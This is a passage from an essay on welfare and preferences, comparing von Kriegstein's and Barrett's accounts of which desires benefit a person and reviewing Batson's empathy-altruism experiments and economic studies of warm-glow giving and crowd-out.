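Anyone who bases welfare on what people want has to explain why satisfying one wish benefits a person more than satisfying another. Von Kriegstein argues that if we find the right scale for measuring this benefit, we do not need a separate test of which wishes are relevant to the person's welfare, because irrelevant wishes will score zero.

He supports this with five versions of the story about the train, in all of which the traveller sincerely wants the stranger to recover and the stranger does:

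1. The traveller never thinks of him again.
2. The traveller reads about the recovery in the local news and is mildly pleased.
3. The traveller secretly gives some money towards the medical bills but never learns what happened.
4. The traveller starts a research foundation to find a cure and gives it most of his time, but never learns what happened.
5. The traveller does the same, hears of the recovery through the foundation's records, and is elated.

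Von Kriegstein thinks the recovery does nothing for the traveller's welfare in version 1, something in versions 2 and 3, more in version 4 and a great deal in version 5. He sees no reason to treat the step from version 1 to version 2 as different in kind from the others.

His proposal uses two scales, and which one applies depends on whether the person believes that the favoured event has happened. If she does not believe it, he calls her attitude a desire, and the scale is conative commitment, or how far she is acting or has resolved to act to bring the event about. If she does believe it, he says that she takes pleasure in the event, and the scale is hedonic tone, or how pleasant it feels to her. When the event does obtain,

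benefit = conative commitment, for a desire;
benefit = hedonic tone, for taking pleasure.

Commitment requires more than a tendency to act if things were different. Someone pleased that there is ice cream in the freezer might have bought some if there had been none, but she isn't committed to anything. Von Kriegstein explains hedonic tone with a comparison borrowed from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Very different experiences can be more or less pleasant, just as sounds as different as a violin's and a drum's can be louder or softer.

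Neither scale measures how strongly a person prefers something. Von Kriegstein thinks the rise in human life expectancy over the past hundred years is far more valuable than Germany's victory in the 2014 World Cup, and if only one of them could have happened, he would choose the longer lives. But the World Cup victory gives him more pleasure, so it does more for his welfare. If he is right, we could know all of a person's preferences and how strong each one is and still not know how well her life was going.

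He chose these scales because he thinks they show how central an attitude is to who the person is, as a being that can fare well or badly. If she works for something, it becomes one of her projects. If something delights her, she cares about it before she has stopped to judge it. Someone may wish for peace in Ukraine without intending to do anything about it, and soberly judge it a good thing when it comes. Her attitude has neither feature, so on this account the peace does not make her better off.

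This explains the difference that the existence condition could not. The novelist may have worked on her books for forty years and taken pains to keep them in print, so her commitment is high. The man with the even number has never done anything about his wish, and could hardly do anything if he tried, so his commitment is zero. Von Kriegstein does not settle whether posthumous success can benefit anybody, but if it can, his scale indicates which successes would. Awkwardly, if the man left his fortune to a secret society with instructions to end civilisation an even number of years after his death, his commitment would be very high, and he would have as strong a claim to benefit as the novelist.

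On this theory, the daughter's award is good for her father if he has coached her for years or is overjoyed when he hears of it, whether he wanted it for her sake or his own. That seems to fit most parents. The witness is a harder case. She is giving up nearly everything to testify, so her commitment could hardly be higher, and the theory implies that doing her duty is very good for her. Testifying can still be a sacrifice, since what she loses may be worth more. Von Kriegstein accepts the same result for the father who dies for his sons. He thinks the father is better off if his sons prosper than if he dies in vain. But the witness may take no joy in testifying and may do it entirely for other people. Her commitment shows how much she will do to testify, and it is not obvious why a larger sacrifice should bring her a larger benefit.

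Von Kriegstein considers a different objection. Suppose your friend has an incurable disease. You badly want her to recover, but you can do nothing about it, so you have no commitment to her recovery. You also plan to buy a pair of jeans next week, which takes a little commitment. According to the objection, your friend's recovery surely matters more to your welfare than the jeans. Von Kriegstein replies that your deep unhappiness about her illness counts heavily against your welfare, and that you would be elated if she recovered. He gives no extra weight to what you would do if you could help, because that would count the same concern twice.

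The reply works as long as you know how your friend is. If you lose touch and never hear that she recovered, her recovery scores zero on both scales, like the stranger's in version 1, and the jeans still score something. People who think a close friend's fate matters more to their own lives than a stranger's, even when they hear of neither, will find this hard to accept.

### For whose sake?

The father and the witness suggest that something is missing from both definitions. We would like to know not only what they want and how much they put into it, but for whom they want it. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, builds this into the structure of desire. Philosophers commonly treat a desire as a relation between three things, which he writes D(*A*, *x*, *s*): agent *A* desires that *x* obtain with strength *s*. He adds a fourth place for what he calls the target, the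 one for whose sake the agent desires it:

D(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*).

His main argument for the extra place is the award. Imagine that the daughter accuses her father of wanting her to win only for his own sake, and not for hers. Everybody understands the accusation, so there must be a difference between the desire she thinks he has and the one she would like him to have. The agent is the father in both. The object is the same too, namely that she win, and we can stipulate that the two desires are equally strong. A relation with three places would therefore describe them identically. With four places they come apart:

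D(father, daughter wins, *s*, father)
D(father, daughter wins, *s*, daughter).

A desire can also have more than one target. If two people will get equal credit for a project, either may want it to succeed for his own sake, for his partner's, or for both in any proportion.

Barrett credits the underlying idea to Darwall's *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), which describes what it means to want something "for someone's sake". Darwall writes that when we care for a person, our desire has a direct object, the person's good, and an indirect object, the person himself. To show what the indirect object adds, he borrows Mill's observation that people can come to want money as an end simply because they have long associated it with other things they want. Someone could conceivably come to want another person's good in the same way, or on a whim, without caring about the person. If things then went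 badly for that person, the one who wanted their good would be frustrated, as anyone is when a wish fails, whereas someone who cared would be sad on that person's behalf.

"For the sake of" has other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. Doing something for the sake of a result means doing it as a means to that result, and wanting something for its own sake means wanting it as an end. A target is a person or other concrete thing, not a result, so the father may want the award only as an end and still want it for his daughter's sake.

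We might be able to explain the difference without a fourth place. Perhaps the possessive father wants the award only as a means to his own warm glow of parental success, and the devoted father wants it as a means to his daughter's glow. Their intrinsic desires would then differ, and talk of targets would be shorthand for that difference. Barrett agrees that this might work for the award but thinks it fails where the desire is intrinsic. Suppose a friend's child is in danger, and you want the child to be safe as an end. You might want this for the child's sake, for your friend's sake, or for no one's in particular. A sceptic could insist that wanting it for your friend's sake is just wanting your friend not to lose a child. That redescription seems available more often than Barrett allows. But it is less natural in the father's case, since he can want his daughter to win for her sake without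 wanting the award to bring her anything else.

According to the revised theory of welfare, something is good for *A* to the extent that *A* intrinsically desires it for *A*'s own sake. Only desires whose target is the agent then count towards the sum of satisfactions and frustrations over a life. The traveller presumably wants the stranger cured for the stranger's sake, so the cure does not benefit him. Barrett thinks this is so even if the traveller hears about the cure and has wanted it all along, whereas von Kriegstein thinks the traveller benefits slightly if the news pleases him. They need not disagree about the pleasure itself, because the traveller may well want pleasant experiences for his own sake.

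The account seems to describe people who act from conscience, such as the witness, better than either of the earlier definitions does. If she wants to do her duty for the sake of the gang's victims, or simply because it is right, testifying can be what she most wants and still leave her worse off. If she also wants, for her own sake, to be a morally upright person, she gains something by testifying, as she would by completing any other personal project.

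A desire to do what is right need not have a target. Similarly, someone may want there to be beauty in the world without wanting it for anybody. Barrett accepts describing such desires either as untargeted or as having a general target, such as the universe. Either way, satisfying them does not benefit the agent. The woman abroad may want her river clean for the sake of the people who swim there, or for no one's sake. In both cases, a clean river does not improve her welfare, however strongly she wants it. If she also wants it clean for her own sake, because she grew up on its banks and still thinks of it as hers, she benefits when it stays clean.

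Parents are the hardest case for this kind of view. Years before Barrett wrote, von Kriegstein criticised a similar proposal by Wayne Sumner, who held that a wish is irrelevant to a person's welfare if he has it on disinterested grounds. Sumner had wanted apartheid in South Africa to end because it was unjust, and did not think he was better off when it ended. Von Kriegstein objects that people can benefit from something they do not want for themselves. Many parents want their children to prosper for the children's sake, and surely it is good for these parents when the children do.

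On Barrett's account, the answer is that people in close relationships come to want good things for each other partly for their own sakes, as well as for the other person's. That is plausible for most parents. But it means that a mother who wanted her son to flourish purely for his sake would gain nothing when he did, apart from any pleasure she took in it, while a more possessive mother would gain a good deal. One can accept this as exactly what makes the first mother selfless, but anyone who thinks that both mothers gain will prefer von Kriegstein's scales.

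### Is the target an explanation?

The solution may seem too easy, because saying that something is good for me if I want it for my own sake sounds like restating the problem. Barrett admits that he had this reaction himself at first. But he denies that the fourth place is ad hoc, because his argument from the award does not mention welfare.

Another complaint is that the account is incomplete until somebody explains what it is to want a thing for one's own sake. Barrett compares a desire's target to its strength. Economists often define strength by a person's preferences among gambles, but many philosophers take it to be a basic psychological fact that needs no definition. Barrett thinks targets are basic in the same way. If he is wrong and somebody finds a definition, the theory of welfare can adopt it.

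This answers the logical complaint, since every theory leaves some of its terms undefined, but it gives us no way to find out what a person's targets are. The father may say that he wants the award only for his daughter, and she may not believe him. The four-place formula will not settle who is right. Darwall's remarks about sadness help a little, because they connect the target with something we can observe. If the father is angry when she loses but not sorry for her, she has some evidence for her accusation.

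The charge of circularity is more serious, and it began as an objection to Darwall. On his rational care theory, what is good for someone is what one ought to want for her for her sake, that is, insofar as one cares for her. He saw that he could not then define caring as a concern for what is good for a person. He answered that caring is a natural psychological state, which we can recognise and refer to without defining it. He points out that we often say someone wants his friend to do well because he cares for her, but we never explain his caring by saying that he wants her to do well. So caring seems more basic than the desire.

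Rosati (2006), in *Darwall on Welfare and Rational Care*, was not persuaded. As Barrett presents the worry, to want something for someone's sake may just be to want it insofar as it is good for her. Rosati remarks elsewhere that the theory does not really provide an analysis of welfare, though she believes that the insight behind it is "deeply right". Applied to Barrett, the circle would be a small one:

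1. Something is good for me if I want it for my own sake.
2. I want it for my own sake if I want it insofar as it is good for me.
3. So something is good for me if I want it insofar as it is good for me.

Barrett replies that step 2 is ambiguous, and that on one reading it means the thing I want really is good for me. But the target of a desire is a psychological fact, and people can want things for someone's sake that do her no good. A parent who gives a sick child a useless remedy still acts for the child's sake. This reply is convincing because any theory of welfare should allow for this ordinary kind of mistake.

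Alternatively, step 2 might mean that I want the thing while thinking of it as good for me. Barrett argues that even this would not make the theory strictly circular, since it explains a fact about welfare by what people think, not by that same fact. He compares it to a crude moral relativism on which an act is wrong if most people believe it is wrong, which may be false but is not circular. Still, such relativism would give little guidance to anyone trying to work out what is wrong, and a theory of welfare built in the same way would help no more. Barrett concedes that such a theory of welfare seems somewhat odd.

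Barrett therefore relies mainly on examples in which someone wants a thing for another person's sake without believing that it will improve that person's welfare. In one, a parent accepts that his grown child, who lives in debauchery, is very well off. He still wants the child to be virtuous, for the child's sake, even if virtue makes the child worse off. In another, Barrett imagines wanting a friend's campaign for a local ordinance to succeed, for the friend's sake. The friend wants it to succeed only for the sake of poorer neighbours, so on Barrett's theory the friend does not benefit from its success.

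These examples make it doubtful that "for someone's sake" just means "as good for her". But they all concern wishes for other people, and the theory depends on wishes for oneself. Suppose the grown child comes to agree with his parent and says, "I want to be virtuous for my own sake, even though it will do nothing for my welfare." On Barrett's account he must be wrong, because wanting virtue for his own sake makes it good for him. Barrett can consistently say this, since a person's own wishes can make something good for him in a way that his parent's wishes cannot. Yet the child's remark seems to make as much sense as the parent's did. The examples therefore defeat the charge of circularity, but they also suggest that people can want things for their own sake that are no part of their welfare.

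On Darwall's theory, something is good for a person only if it makes sense for someone who cares about her to want it for her sake. Merely wanting it for her sake is not enough. He also separates what is good for a person from how much she cares about herself. A depressed man may turn down an evening with friends and admit that going would have been better for him, but see no reason to care. Darwall can agree that the evening would have been good for him, since anyone who cared about him would have wanted him to go. Barrett can agree only if some part of the man still wanted to go for his own sake, or would have wanted to in a better state of mind.

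### A stranger cured for one's own sake

If a preference's target determines whether it is self-regarding, we can change the traveller's target and keep the rest of the case the same. Suppose the traveller wants the stranger cured for the traveller's own sake. Barrett's theory then implies that the cure is good for the traveller, even though the two never meet again. An anonymous referee raised this case with Barrett, and at first it seems as bad for his theory as the original case.

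Barrett answers that the case seems odd only because nobody has told us how the traveller came to have such a wish. We understand a parent who says to a teenager, "please wear a helmet for me". The parent wants the child to be safe partly for the parent's own sake, and would be worse off if the child came to harm. Suppose the traveller felt a real connection with the stranger, as with a kindred spirit, and formed the kind of wish people normally form only about those close to them. Barrett then no longer finds it strange that the stranger's cure is good for the traveller.

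One can also insist that there was no connection and that the traveller just has this wish. Barrett admits that his intuitions about this version are indecisive. If the cure still seems not to benefit the traveller, he says, that is because the wish is pointless, like wanting to spend all day counting blades of grass or to have exactly 92 friends. Worthless desires are already a problem for desire theories. Defenders of these theories may distrust our intuitions about such unusual people, or count only desires that a person could justify or would keep if she were rational and informed. Whichever answer works for the blades of grass should also work for the traveller, and for the man with the even number if he somehow wants it for his own sake.

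It is reasonable to set aside a difficulty that every desire theory shares, but the kindred spirit case remains a problem. The traveller's desire is aimed at himself in both versions, yet the benefit to him is believable only in the version where he feels a connection. This suggests that the connection at least partly explains the benefit. Barrett could say that the connection merely lets us believe that the traveller really does want the cure for his own sake. But a critic can say just as fairly that we benefit from what happens to people who are important in our lives, and that wanting good things for them for our own sakes is a common sign of this benefit, not the reason for it. Von Kriegstein's idea that some attitudes are more central to a person than others comes closer to this thought, although effort and pleasure are imperfect measures of centrality.

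### What a wish is about and whom it is for

A preference can be self-regarding under the existence condition but not in its target, or the other way round. The witness's preference to testify is about her own conduct, and therefore her own life, but she may want to testify for the victims' sake. The father's preference is about his daughter's life, yet he may have it for his own sake. The target is more useful to a theory of welfare, because it explains how the witness can be worse off for getting what she wants. But when we call a preference self-regarding or other-regarding, we are normally describing what it is about. Something like Overvold's test is still the more natural starting point for that, even if it needs some common sense to exclude the preference about the even number of stars.

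The novelist's case remains unsettled under every definition that does not exclude it outright. Barrett leaves open whether satisfying a wish can benefit someone who no longer exists. He is inclined to think it can't, but he considers this a separate question about when satisfying a desire benefits a person, and is glad that his account fits either answer.

| Wish | Existence condition | Commitment and hedonic tone | Own-sake target |
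|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's cure | Does not count: he could recover after the traveller's death | Zero if the traveller does nothing and feels nothing; more with effort or delight | Does not count if the traveller wants it for the stranger's sake; counts if for his own |
| Duty at great cost | Counts: the witness must exist to testify | Counts heavily, though her losses may outweigh it | Does not count if she wants it for others or for no one; counts if she wants for her own sake to be upright |
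| Readers after death | Does not count: the novelist no longer exists | Counts according to her efforts, if events after death can benefit anyone | Counts if she wants them for her own sake and events after death can benefit her |
| Daughter's award | Does not count: she could win after her father's death | Counts according to his efforts and delight, for whoever's sake he wants it | Counts to the extent that he wants it for his own sake |
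| Even number of years | Does not count: the man no longer exists | Zero for an idle wish | Does not count if untargeted; if for his own sake, it raises the problems of worthless and posthumous desires |

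## Does the preference survive when the agent is unaffected?

We can also sort preferences by taking away whatever the agent stands to gain or lose and seeing whether she still wants the same thing. The woman abroad went through a rough version of this when she turned down the pill. Set out in full, the persistence test has four steps:

1. Take two outcomes between which the agent has a preference, such as a clean river and a dirty one.
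2. List what each outcome would do to her. She might swim there on a visit, own a cottage on the bank, or get a cheerful letter about the water.
3. Make these effects the same in both outcomes and leave everything else alone. She never visits, she sold the cottage long ago, and the same cheerful letter comes whether the river is clean or dirty.
4. Ask whether she still prefers the clean river.

We can write an outcome as a pair (*w*, *a*), where *w* describes the rest of the world and *a* describes the agent. At first she compares (clean, *a*₁) with (dirty, *a*₂). After step 3 she compares (clean, *a*) with (dirty, *a*). If she is now indifferent, she wanted the river clean only for what it did for her. If she still prefers the clean river, she has some other reason for wanting it.

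A preference can pass this test and still be weak. Adam Smith, whom Tomasik quotes, thought that a man would lie awake the night before losing his little finger but sleep soundly through the ruin of a hundred million people he had never seen. Smith also thought the man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing those people to save the finger. So he does prefer that they live, even if he never meets them.

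### Three ways to be unaffected

"Unaffected" can mean at least three things:

- **The agent's experience is the same.** The woman feels and believes the same things whether the river is clean or dirty.
- **Nothing in the agent's life is different.** This covers her friendships, achievements, privacy and reputation as well as her experience, including facts about them that she never discovers.
- **The agent no longer exists.** The river gets dirty only after her death.

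Her preference about the river can survive all of these changes, but many preferences survive only some of them. In Tomasik's diary example, a friend leaves you alone in her living room while she showers. A diary marked private is on the shelf, and you are sure nobody would ever find out if you read it. Your friend's experience will be the same either way, yet she would surely still prefer that you didn't read it. Tomasik pictures such preferences as invisible strings that we break when we go against the wishes of someone who isn't there to see us.

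Her preference survives if we hold only her experience fixed. But if you read the diary, her life does change, because you now know what she chose to keep to herself. If we also hold her privacy fixed, you read the diary in neither outcome, and she has nothing left to prefer. The same happens with any preference about one's own life, because making the agent's life identical in both outcomes removes the difference she cared about. On this reading, only other-regarding preferences can survive. But to apply it, we must already know which facts belong to a person's life, the problem that definitions by content tried to solve.

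The dying grandfather's request is about a time when he will no longer exist, as are the instructions in a will. His request therefore passes the test of whether a preference remains when the agent is unaffected, but we cannot tell from this test what he cares about. He may want his grandson to prosper, or he may want his family to obey him and remember him as generous. He can have either wish about the time after his death, but only the first is about someone else.

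One can accept that these preferences survive and still deny that they matter morally. The philosopher Peter Singer defended preference utilitarianism for many years, but Tomasik reports that he later came to think that only consciously experienced events matter. On this later view, reading the diary and ignoring the grandfather's request do no harm in themselves. Tomasik is inclined to disagree. He wants his own preferences about the world carried out whether or not he knows about it, and he thinks he should probably treat other people's the same way.

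Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is often taken to show that people care about more than how things feel to them. The machine can give you any experiences you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, not knowing you were there, and think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, even though the machine offers better experiences than real life.

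Nozick explains this refusal by saying that we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely feel as if we did and were. These are preferences about our own lives. Concern for others, such as children who need looking after, doesn't explain the refusal, because Nozick stipulates that other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. The thought experiment therefore shows that a self-regarding preference can survive even when the agent would never notice whether it was satisfied.

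Tomasik first thought that people who refuse are misjudging the trade. They may give too little weight to future pleasure, get the facts wrong, or say what they think others expect. He later accepted that some people may simply want something different from what he wants. A refusal is weak evidence of such a difference when the person distrusts the machine or dislikes the thought of the tank, and better evidence when she says she believes the machine would work perfectly and objects for that very reason.

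### Content and persistence

Whether a preference is about oneself is therefore a separate question from whether it survives. In the table below, a preference "survives" if the agent would still have it when satisfying it would make no difference to her experience.

| | Survives | Does not survive |
|---|---|---|
| **About the agent's own life** | That nobody read her diary; that people think well of her after her death | That her headache stop |
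| **About something beyond it** | That a river she will never see again stay clean | That a stranger stop screaming, because she cannot bear the noise |

If we defined other-regarding preferences as those that survive when the agent is unaffected, a vain man who cared only about his posthumous fame would count as other-regarding. He wants statues of himself even though he knows he will not be there to enjoy them, and he would not be satisfied if the town put up equally handsome ones of somebody else.

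The wish that the stranger stop screaming is the opposite case. It seems to be about the stranger, but earplugs would serve the listener just as well, because she wants the screaming to stop for her own relief. Like the trout seller's wish for a clean river, most wishes in this cell are really aimed at something in the agent's own life. The persistence test helps expose such aims, but we still have to look at the content of a preference that survives to tell whether it is about the agent or the world beyond her.

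### Judging a world without oneself

When the woman says she wants the river clean after her death, she is expressing a preference she has now about a time when she will have no preferences. So there is no further fact about what she would want then.

If the agent would still exist in the imagined case, there is a fact about what she would want then, and it may conflict with what she wants now. Someone who dreads the experience machine would probably be delighted once he was inside, believing that everything was real. His preference for real life survives if we ask what he now wants for himself, but it may seem to have disappeared if we ask what he would want in the tank. The same difficulty arises in more ordinary cases. A woman selling her house may sincerely want the new owners to keep the old pear tree, even if she never passes that way again, but ten years later she may have forgotten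 the tree.

It seems best to hold the agent's present preference fixed and change only the outcome. Otherwise we would be testing whether she will keep the preference. The woman selling her house cared about the tree for its own sake, although she later stopped caring. But holding the preference fixed makes the test depend on how well people can judge a situation that leaves them out. Someone who pictures the river after her death may picture herself standing on the bank. Her answer may then reflect how she would feel if she saw the dirty water, which is one of the effects we meant to remove.

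Preferences can also be conditional. A man may want his village choir to thrive for its own sake, but only while he lives there. If he loses interest when he imagines moving away, the test classes his preference as self-regarding, like that of the listener who wanted earplugs, even though the choir was never just a means for him.

People can also say they would still care when they wouldn't. Psychologists and economists have therefore tried to actually remove the benefits to the agent and watch what people do.

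### Watching Elaine

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent decades studying whether people ever help others for the others' sake. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) sets out his empathy-altruism hypothesis, that empathic emotion produces motivation whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person for whom one feels it. Batson used "empathic emotion", or "empathic concern", to mean feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. He contrasted it with personal distress, the alarm and unease that people feel when they see someone suffer.

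Both feelings can lead people to help, so we can't tell which one motivated someone just by seeing them help. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an introduction to this research, explains how Batson separated them. If a person helps to relieve her own bad feeling, she should help less when she can easily walk away. If she helps to end the other person's suffering, an easy exit should make no difference, because the suffering continues after she leaves.

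In the first of these experiments, published by Batson and four colleagues in 1981, 44 female students each watched a young woman named Elaine on what seemed to be a live video link. Elaine was supposed to do up to ten rounds of a memory task while receiving electric shocks at random moments. (She was an actress on a recording, and nobody received any shocks.) She reacted badly to the shocks and explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her afraid of them. The experimenter then asked each student whether she was willing to take Elaine's place.

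The researchers varied two things. They told some observers that they would have to watch only the first two rounds, so that those who refused to help could leave, and told others that they would have to watch them all. To vary empathy, they also showed each observer a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either much like the observer's own or very different. With eleven women in each group, the proportions who agreed to trade places were:

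| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine seemed different** | 18% | 64% |
| **Elaine seemed similar** | 91% | 82% |

When observers could leave, 18% of those who thought that Elaine was unlike them took her place, compared with 91% of those who thought that she was like them. Most of the first group behaved as if they wanted to get away from her suffering, whether or not it continued. The groups were tiny, so each person accounts for about nine percentage points, but the gap is far too large to attribute to one or two unusual volunteers.

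Batson and his colleagues later sorted participants by the feelings they reported. In a 1983 study described by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, participants said how many rounds of shocks they would take for Elaine or for a man named Charlie. When participants had to watch every round, those who mainly felt distress were more likely to help than those who mainly felt empathy. We would expect this if the distressed participants helped in order to spare themselves the sight. According to In-Mind, more than half a dozen experiments have used the same logic, and people with low empathic concern consistently helped less when escape was easy.

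These results count heavily against the idea that people help only to avoid watching someone suffer. But observers who take the easy exit still know that Elaine is getting shocks. They may expect to feel guilty afterward, or worry about what the experimenter thinks of them.

### Other things a helper might be after

Batson's critics proposed one such benefit after another, and he and his colleagues tried to rule each one out. In 1986 Fultz and four colleagues, including Batson, tested whether people who feel empathy help because they fear disapproval. In one study, participants believed that nobody, not even the person in need, would know if they declined to help. Those who reported more empathy were still more likely to offer help. In a second study, the researchers varied both empathy and the chance that others would judge the participant. Greater empathy was associated with more helping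 whether that chance was high or low.

McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does Empathy Promote Helping by Activating Altruistic Motivation or Concern About Social Evaluation?*, repeated this work in a preregistered study of 280 undergraduates. They asked participants to take the perspective of a lonely stranger and varied whether the decision to help would stay anonymous. Both instructions mostly had the expected effects on what participants felt and believed, but neither significantly changed how much they helped. Participants who reported more empathy did help more.

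McCauley and colleagues call this a partial success. It seems to me rather awkward for Batson's hypothesis, which is about what empathy causes. If warm-hearted people both feel more empathy and help more, empathy would be associated with helping even if it didn't influence it. An experiment can rule this out by raising people's empathy and checking whether they help more, but here they did not help significantly more. This was a replication of the study on anonymity, though, so it doesn't change the results about escape.

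Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to feel better. An easy exit would not remove this motive, because a person can leave the room and still be sad. Batson's group responded by telling some participants to expect something else to lift their mood. This should have reduced helping if people helped only to cheer themselves up, but participants with high empathy helped just as often. Similar experiments tested whether people help to avoid guilt or shame, or for the pleasure of seeing the victim's relief.

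Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), object to testing self-interested motives one at a time. If one experiment shows that guilt does not explain helping, and another shows that sadness does not, sadness may still have caused the helping in the first and guilt in the second. The dispute is between altruism and all self-interested motives together, so researchers should address several of these motives at once.

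They also proposed a new rival explanation, "oneness". They argue that when we take the perspective of someone close to us, we come to see part of ourselves in that person, so helping that person is partly helping ourselves. In their first study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose among seven responses that ranged from doing nothing to letting the person move in rent-free. To measure oneness, the researchers asked the students to pick one of seven pairs of circles, which overlapped to different degrees, and to say how far they would use the word "we" for the relationship.

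On a scale from 0 to 8.3 of how burdensome the help would be, students offered an average of 1.20 to a near stranger and 6.89 to a family member. Those who felt more empathic concern offered more, even after the researchers controlled for distress and sadness. But when the researchers also controlled for oneness, empathic concern no longer had a significant effect. Oneness by itself accounted for 30% of the variation in helping, and empathic concern for less than half a per cent. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked 74 other students about a person who had died and left two children without a home, and again in a third study with 263 students.

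These students said what they would do in imaginary situations, whereas Batson's thought they were about to receive shocks. The researchers also varied the closeness of the relationship rather than oneness itself, and close relationships involve love, a sense of duty and the expectation of help in return. A student who picks two heavily overlapping circles to represent herself and her sister may just mean that they are very close, and it would then be unsurprising that her choice predicts what she would do for her sister.

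Batson agreed that his hypothesis needs a clear distinction between self and other, but he doubted that the two ever merge, "except perhaps in some mystical states". Cialdini and colleagues reply that there is evidence of merging in ordinary life. For example, people take longer to say whether a trait describes them when they and someone close to them differ in that trait. But they add that only people's ideas of themselves merge, and that nobody confuses their own body or situation with another person's.

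I think this concession weakens their conclusion. A man who feels at one with his evicted brother still knows that his brother is the one who needs somewhere to sleep. He would not be satisfied if someone gave him a second flat and left his brother on the street. He wants his brother to have a home, and that preference is about his brother's life even if a sense of shared identity produced it. He might also want it partly for his own sake, but we cannot tell whether he does from a pair of circles.

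### Wanting the child to have books, and wanting to give them

Batson varied what a person could gain by leaving. Economists have instead kept the benefit to the recipient the same and varied who provides it. Someone who cares only about the recipient should not mind whether she or somebody else gives the money.

In 1989 the economist James Andreoni proposed that many donors want the recipient to be better off but also get a private benefit from the act of giving, which he called "warm glow". In this terminology, a donor who cares only about what the recipient gets is a pure altruist, and one who also gets a warm glow is an impure altruist.

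Suppose a donor has $46, a foundation has already given $4 towards books for a child, and she adds $20. The child gets $24 worth of books and she keeps $26. Then somebody moves $6 from her to the foundation's gift, so she has $40 and the foundation gives $10. If she cuts her own gift by $6, to $14, the child still gets $24 and she still keeps $26. A pure altruist will do that, because she liked this division best before and nothing she cares about has changed. Economists call this complete crowd-out. An impure altruist loses some warm glow if she gives only $14, so she might give $15. Her gift then falls by $5 for the $6 taken from her, so crowd-out is 5/6, or about 83%.

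Most earlier experiments found incomplete crowd-out, which researchers took as evidence of warm glow. Andreoni measured 71.5% in 1993, and Bolton and Katok 73.7% in 1998. But Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, show that a single measurement cannot tell us how much of each motive a donor has. They use the utility function

*U* = (1 − *α* − *β*) ln *x* + *α* ln *G* + *β* ln *g*,

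where *x* is the money the donor keeps, *G* is the total that the recipient gets from everyone, and *g* is the donor's own gift. The weight *α* measures her altruism and *β* her warm glow. Suppose a study finds crowd-out of 80% when others give $10. That would fit a donor with *α* = 0.40 and *β* = 0.10, who cares mostly about the recipient. It would also fit one with *α* = 0 and *β* = 0.80, who always gives away 80% of what she has. If we take a dollar from her, she gives 80 cents less, and she doesn't care at all what the recipient gets.

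We can tell such donors apart by measuring crowd-out again where others give more. One more dollar for the recipient is worth *α*/*G* to the donor, so it matters less to her as the total grows. One more dollar of her own giving brings a warm glow worth *β*/*g*, which does not depend directly on what others give. The recipient's need therefore mostly motivates an impure altruist when others give little, and warm glow mostly motivates her when they give a lot, so her crowd-out should fall as other people's gifts rise.

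Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested this with 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a different child, aged between one and twelve, whose home had suffered a serious fire. The Red Cross would give the child books, paid for by a fixed donation from a foundation plus whatever the student chose to add. The students knew that nobody else was providing books. Each student decided how much to give under six budgets, and the researchers carried out one of these decisions at random. Each student's choices were anonymous.

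When the researchers raised the foundation's gift from $4 to $10 and cut the student's money from $46 to $40, crowd-out was 97%, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete. When they raised the foundation's gift from $28 to $34 and made the same cut, crowd-out was 82%, and they could reject the hypothesis that it was complete. Pure altruism predicts complete crowd-out, so someone who ran only one of these comparisons would have reached a different conclusion about whether the students were pure altruists depending on which one they ran.

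The fall in crowd-out fits impure altruism, but the evidence for the fall is modest. The researchers call it statistically significant at *p* = 0.07, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The result was clearer when they raised the foundation's gift and left the students' $40 unchanged. Students then cut their gifts by about 64 cents for each extra dollar when the foundation was giving little, and by about 42 cents when it was giving a lot (*p* = 0.013 for the difference). Donors who wanted only the warm glow would not have cut their gifts at all.

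For all the students together, the researchers estimated *α* at 0.594 and *β* at 0.021, so warm glow made up about 3% of the combined weight. When they estimated each student's weights separately, they classified 37 as pure altruists, 33 as impure altruists and 8 as people who gave only for the warm glow. They could not estimate weights for the other seven, mostly because those students always gave everything or nothing.

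These weights do not carry over directly to gifts to a large charity. The researchers estimate that once other people's gifts passed about $62, a donor with $40 would give an extra dollar only for the warm glow. That estimate depends on the formula they chose and goes well beyond $34, the highest level they measured. But it shows how the same person could give to one child almost entirely for the child's benefit and to a famous charity mostly for the sake of giving.

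"Warm glow" is also a slightly misleading name for *β*, because a donor with a high *β* need not be after a pleasant feeling. *β* covers every reason for wanting the gift to be one's own, including guilt about giving away less than a certain share of one's income. A person who takes no pleasure in giving but thinks it her duty to do her part would look the same in the data.

A high *α* also does not prove that a donor's preference would survive if she never knew the outcome. The students believed that the children would get the books. A student who wanted a child to have them and a student who wanted the pleasure of picturing a happy child would both care about the total rather than who paid for it, so both would count as pure altruists. To separate them, an experiment would have to offer a choice like the woman's choice about the pill, between a child who gets the books while the donor believes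 otherwise and a child who gets nothing while the donor believes the child got them.

Even then, the donor would know at the moment of choosing what she was about to do. An egoist could still say that the woman turns down the pill only because the thought of a filthy river is unpleasant while she is deciding. No experiment can remove that thought, since people cannot choose between outcomes without thinking about them. But it is hard to believe that she gives up years of contentment to avoid a few seconds of discomfort. Butler's point about food also applies here, since the thought would hardly bother her unless she already cared about the river.

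## How is the distinction written in a utility function?

Economists usually separate self-regarding from other-regarding preferences by what goes into the utility function. For example, to estimate how much students cared whether a child got books, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues put the child's books into the students' utility functions, along with the money the students kept.

Let an allocation be a list *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ), where *x*ᵢ is what person *i* gets. Person *i* is purely self-regarding if her ranking of allocations depends only on her own share:

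*U*ᵢ(*x*) = *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ).

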